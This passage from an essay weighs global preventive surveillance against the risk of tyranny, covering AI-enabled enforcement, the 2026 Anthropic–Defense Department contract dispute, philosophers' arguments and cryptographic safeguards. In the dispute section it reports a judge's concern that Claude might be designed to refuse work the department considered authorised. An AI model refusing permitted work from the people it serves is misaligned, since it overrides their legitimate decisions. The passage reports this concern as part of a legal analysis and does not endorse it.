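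A rise of 25 percentage points would outweigh the benefit in every row of the table above, but Caplan's figures cover a thousand years and the table covers one century. If the dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of appearing per century, it has a 65 per cent chance of appearing within a thousand years, so a flawless system could still be worth the risk. But the system would have to last a thousand years to give that protection. The features that would let it last that long, such as the ability to defeat every rebellion and outlive every leader, would also make a tyranny permanent.

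AI could also remove tyrants' need for people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, police and soldiers in Leipzig stood aside while about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. A month later a border officer in Berlin, overwhelmed by the crowd and unable to get clear instructions, opened his gate. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order and one refusal is enough to stop it, an order that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004 per cent chance of being carried out. An order that needs only ten people has a 90 per cent chance.

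Surveillance already requires fewer people than it once did. At the Stasi's ratio of one full-time officer to 180 people, watching the whole world would take 46 million officers. The High-tech Panopticon would need about 9.2 million if its AI raised one false alarm per person per month. If the AI also settled 99 per cent of those alarms, it would need only 92,000, few enough for a ruler to choose and reward carefully. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the need for human enforcers has limited how far autocrats can go, because there are things people refuse to do, and that AI could remove this limit.

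Some evidence from China suggests that AI helps a government keep control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. Places that had bought more of it later had fewer protests in conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather. The study covers protests, not revolutions. Because these governments still employed plenty of police, it shows AI strengthening human enforcers rather than replacing them.

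### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

AI companies can refuse to let a government use their technology for surveillance. Anthropic tried this in 2026. It allowed national security agencies to use its model Claude, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

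The dispute was about whether a supplier could rule out mass surveillance by contract, and none of this shows that the department was planning it. A term that allows any lawful use gives citizens no protection beyond the law itself, which may have gaps. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant and maintained that this was legal. But there is also a case against letting a company decide, since voters cannot remove its directors. The appeals judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

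The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report reproduced in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is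 Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the courts decide, the department has been finding other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished switching suppliers for classified work. If a government could choose among five suppliers, and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing a request, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3 per cent. One company's refusal can cause delay and publicity, which may matter a good deal in a democracy, but it can't prevent surveillance that another company is willing to support.

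### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer thinks governments should have very little power, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he set out an argument for an intrusive state that he found hard to answer. He was not defending censorship or prison camps, and he admitted choosing the title to attract readers.

Huemer observes that technology keeps becoming more potent and more efficient, and that people can nearly always turn it to bad ends. If that continues for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and among 8 billion people, somebody will want to. He considers three responses. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but may not be able to predict which those are. People could build defences, but he thinks destruction is usually cheaper than protection. That leaves monitoring everyone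 all the time, government officials above all. He also lists a fourth option, "a better alternative", which he left blank for his readers to fill in.

Some readers suggested better moral education. Huemer replied that evolution has shaped people to survive and culture teaches them not to kill, yet suicides and murders still happen. Such influences make destructive acts rare, but not rare enough if 8 billion people can each end the world. Another reader objected that states have been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed but said this did not solve the problem of dangerous individuals. According to a comment in the online discussion *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, he was still calling that problem "the strongest argument for a strong state" in 2021.

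He supports the argument with a calculation about future people. If humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to be born. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But if surveillance adds a one-in-a-million risk of a tyranny that lasts all that time, the same calculation gives an expected 100 million blighted lives. A vast future makes both dangers more important, but it doesn't show which is greater.

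### States as a source of catastrophe

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, which would make it a mistake even if reducing that risk were the only goal. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. By some estimates, the Mongol conquests killed more than a tenth of the world's people. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and no foreign enemy forced it to.

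Tabarrok thinks a world state would have strong reasons to behave badly even if its founders meant well. It would have to stay in power to prevent disasters, so it would treat opposition as a threat to humanity. It might hold back harmless inventions that could create rivals. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself, and might search for black balls that it forbade everyone else to look for. A state that can solve a problem also doesn't necessarily do so. Most governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies, but they keep them because farmers care more about them than taxpayers do.

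Much of this is a persuasive warning against assuming that a powerful government will use its power well, but the historical comparison is weaker. States have killed far more people than individuals have, but no individual has yet had the means to kill millions. If a recipe for ruin appeared, that record would no longer be a good guide, which was Huemer's point. Tabarrok's argument also applies mainly to a permanent world state with general powers. A narrow agreement, such as one to inspect factories that make AI chips, would give its officials much less power to abuse.

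The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from individuals is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had never seen a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more harm with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small groups and not found one.

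Kelly's claim is hard to test. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner and killed the 149 other people on board, but a saboteur could have drowned as many on a crowded ship centuries earlier. Since Hanson wrote, AI has greatly reduced the cost of breaking into a hardened test network, to $168 in AISI's trial. This is the kind of trend he asked for, but it measures what attackers could do rather than the damage they have done. Like humanity's record of survival, a flat record of past damage is weak evidence about tools not yet invented.

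Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that calls for less. The example in the table has this problem, since changing a few guesses reverses its conclusion. He objects that Bostrom looked for new advantages of governance but said almost nothing about its dangers because he considered them well known. Hanson thinks researchers should look just as hard for new dangers. He would rather make governments work better in general, so that people get more of the benefits of governance and fewer of the drawbacks.

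### How coercion could add to the danger

Repression could also increase the number of attackers. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later contacts an alien civilisation, she invites it to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy the world. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creates more of these people and governments respond with more surveillance.

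Even a small effect would matter. If living under the Panopticon turned one person in 100,000 into a would-be destroyer, it would add 83,000 people to the original 8,000. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the police could then miss only about one attempt in 9 million, instead of one in 800,000. If they missed one in 80,000, their chance of stopping everyone would fall from 90 per cent to 32 per cent, and in the earlier example the system would no longer be worthwhile.

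Evidence on how often this happens outside fiction is mixed. The economist Alberto Abadie found in 2006 that the risk of terrorism was highest in countries with intermediate political freedom, and lower in both free and highly authoritarian countries. Harsh repression may therefore prevent attacks even while making more people want to carry them out. That would be little comfort if a single successful attack could end civilisation. Ćirković thinks people who have turned against humanity because they hate tyranny may be easier to win back, since their anger began with a sound moral judgement.

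Some catastrophes would have no attacker for the police to stop. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilisation could collapse because its technologies depend on one another too closely. If a society needs N systems to keep working, and each fails independently with probability F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If 100 essential systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5 per cent. Hidden connections make matters worse. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all got a pigment from the same damaged factory. Companies invest too little in preventing such failures because much of the harm falls on others. Manheim does not claim that a collapse is close, and he thinks global governance could help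 by encouraging sturdier technology. But preventive policing would not reduce this risk, because these failures can happen without anyone intending harm.

A worldwide surveillance system could itself become fragile. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If every freedom tag ran the same software, one bad update could cut off police surveillance everywhere at once. A society that had let dangerous technologies spread because it relied on surveillance to contain them would then be more exposed than if it had never built the system.

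### Designs that limit the watchers

Bostrom proposes safeguards he calls structured transparency, under which several independent parties must consent and each official sees only what they need. He warns that without such limits, a surveillance system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

Engineers can build the requirement for consent into the encryption. Suppose the key that unlocks a person's recordings is the number 7. A computer picks another number at random, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x. A judge receives the result for x = 1, which is 10, a parliamentary inspector the result for x = 2, which is 13, and a privacy regulator the result for x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can draw the straight line through their points and find the key, 7, where x is zero. One person can't find it alone, because a line through a single point could have any slope. Real systems use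 enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and they can require any number of keyholders to agree.

That number is hard to choose. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request, and a 1 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance of blocking a real emergency request |
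|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 in 20 |

If three or more must agree, the keyholders alone would cause failures more often than the one time in 800,000 that civilisation could tolerate. If two are enough, about one abusive request in 12 succeeds, so an official who can keep asking will soon get one approved. More reliable keyholders would ease this conflict. But the table's figures also depend on the keyholders deciding independently, and they might all owe their jobs to the same president.

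Apple came close to introducing a limited version of structured transparency. In August 2021 it announced a system to detect known images of child abuse among photographs uploaded to its cloud storage. Each phone would compare the photographs with coded versions of images supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. Apple would not be able to look at any match until an account had about 30. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to search for political images instead. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different pictures that the software treated as identical. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

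The cryptography would have hidden innocent people's photographs from Apple, but it could not have stopped future governments from telling Apple to look for other things. The system also relied on an existing list of forbidden images, so, like encrypted DNA screening, it could not have detected a danger nobody had listed.

Nielsen has a more ambitious aim, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now, including privacy in many forms and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where that is possible and very strong practical safeguards everywhere else, since a system that has to work in the real world can't be mathematically proved safe as a whole. He presents the idea as a response to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks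 would work only if everyone who built powerful AI had good intentions.

He is somewhat encouraged that companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm, even though Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi had about a typical East German. He does not propose these companies as a model, but he would like to understand why the abuses haven't been worse. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no real competition, and have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. Their designers served a government or a company rather than the people being watched, so many obvious improvements may remain untried. The messaging app Signal shows what engineers can do when they put users first, but it protects people by collecting very little information, which surveillance cannot do.

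One possible reason the harm has been small is that these companies operate mostly in countries with courts, elections and a free press, and that customers can leave. Those conditions would be weakest under the world government that some black balls might require. Nielsen's proposal is only a sketch, and he says developing it would take extensive work. He suspects there are better solutions than universal surveillance but doesn't yet know which is the most promising.

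Some parts of such a system already exist. Engineers can split a cryptographic key among several holders, search encrypted data for items on a list and keep records that reveal tampering. Courts and oversight boards can review how officials use their powers, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with American telephone records. But nobody has built a system that can interpret everything a person does, conceal all of it except a real threat, and prove to outsiders that no hidden copy exists. Nor has anyone found a way to stop a later government from changing the rules. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took power.
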